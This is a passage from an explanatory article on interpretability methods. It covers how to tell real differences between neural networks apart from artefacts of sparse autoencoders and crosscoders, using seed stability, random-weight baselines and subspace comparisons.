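| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Crosscoder, with input from all networks | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Crosscoder, with input from one network at a time | 0.32 | 0.00 |

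The last two rows show how much of a crosscoder's apparent consistency comes from adding the encoders' outputs together. It disappears when the crosscoder gets input from only one network. Separately trained dictionaries list their features in different orders, so the zero for separate autoencoders doesn't mean that the networks have no concepts in common.

In a test, people were better at picking out a feature's counterpart in another network when the feature had a high alignment score, so the scores capture something people can recognize. But the framework can't test whether networks converge, because it assumes they all recover the same set of concepts. It also has no separate term for features that only one network has, although shared and private factors remained distinct in a test on artificial data.

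### Separating the network from the tool

The comparisons by Wang and colleagues suggest that before attributing a difference to two networks, researchers should measure how much two autoencoders trained on the same network differ. If the difference between networks is no larger, it isn't evidence that the networks diverge.

The same reasoning applies to a single feature. Suppose a feature reappears in 75 percent of new autoencoders trained on the same network. If a second network represents the concept in the same way, one autoencoder trained on that network will miss the feature a quarter of the time. If the feature reappears 95 percent of the time, three independent autoencoders would all miss it only once in 8,000 cases, so its absence from all three would be good evidence that the networks represent the concept differently. Training so many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, but *Neighbor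 Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that six statistics from a single run can rank a stable feature above an unstable one about 87 percent of the time.

If individual features don't match, researchers can compare the subspaces they span. For the circle, this would show that the two dictionaries describe the same plane. Researchers should also repeat the comparison with another autoencoder design, because repeated runs of one design share its assumptions. For example, if two networks seem to differ only when the autoencoders use ReLU features, one network may represent a concept in a form that a flat boundary can't isolate.

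Apparent agreement between features should also be checked against models with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Many features still had convincing automatic descriptions, but few were stable across seeds. Lan and colleagues found little similarity between features from trained and random versions of Pythia-70M, which makes it less likely that the text alone caused the similarity they found between trained models.

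The most direct way to check whether a second network represents a concept is to use its activations without training a second dictionary, as Minder and colleagues did. Their method relies on the base and chat models having nearly the same coordinates, so unrelated networks would first need a map between their activations. Testing whether the network also uses the concept would require changing its activations along the concept's direction, much as Cheng and colleagues replaced a whole hidden state.
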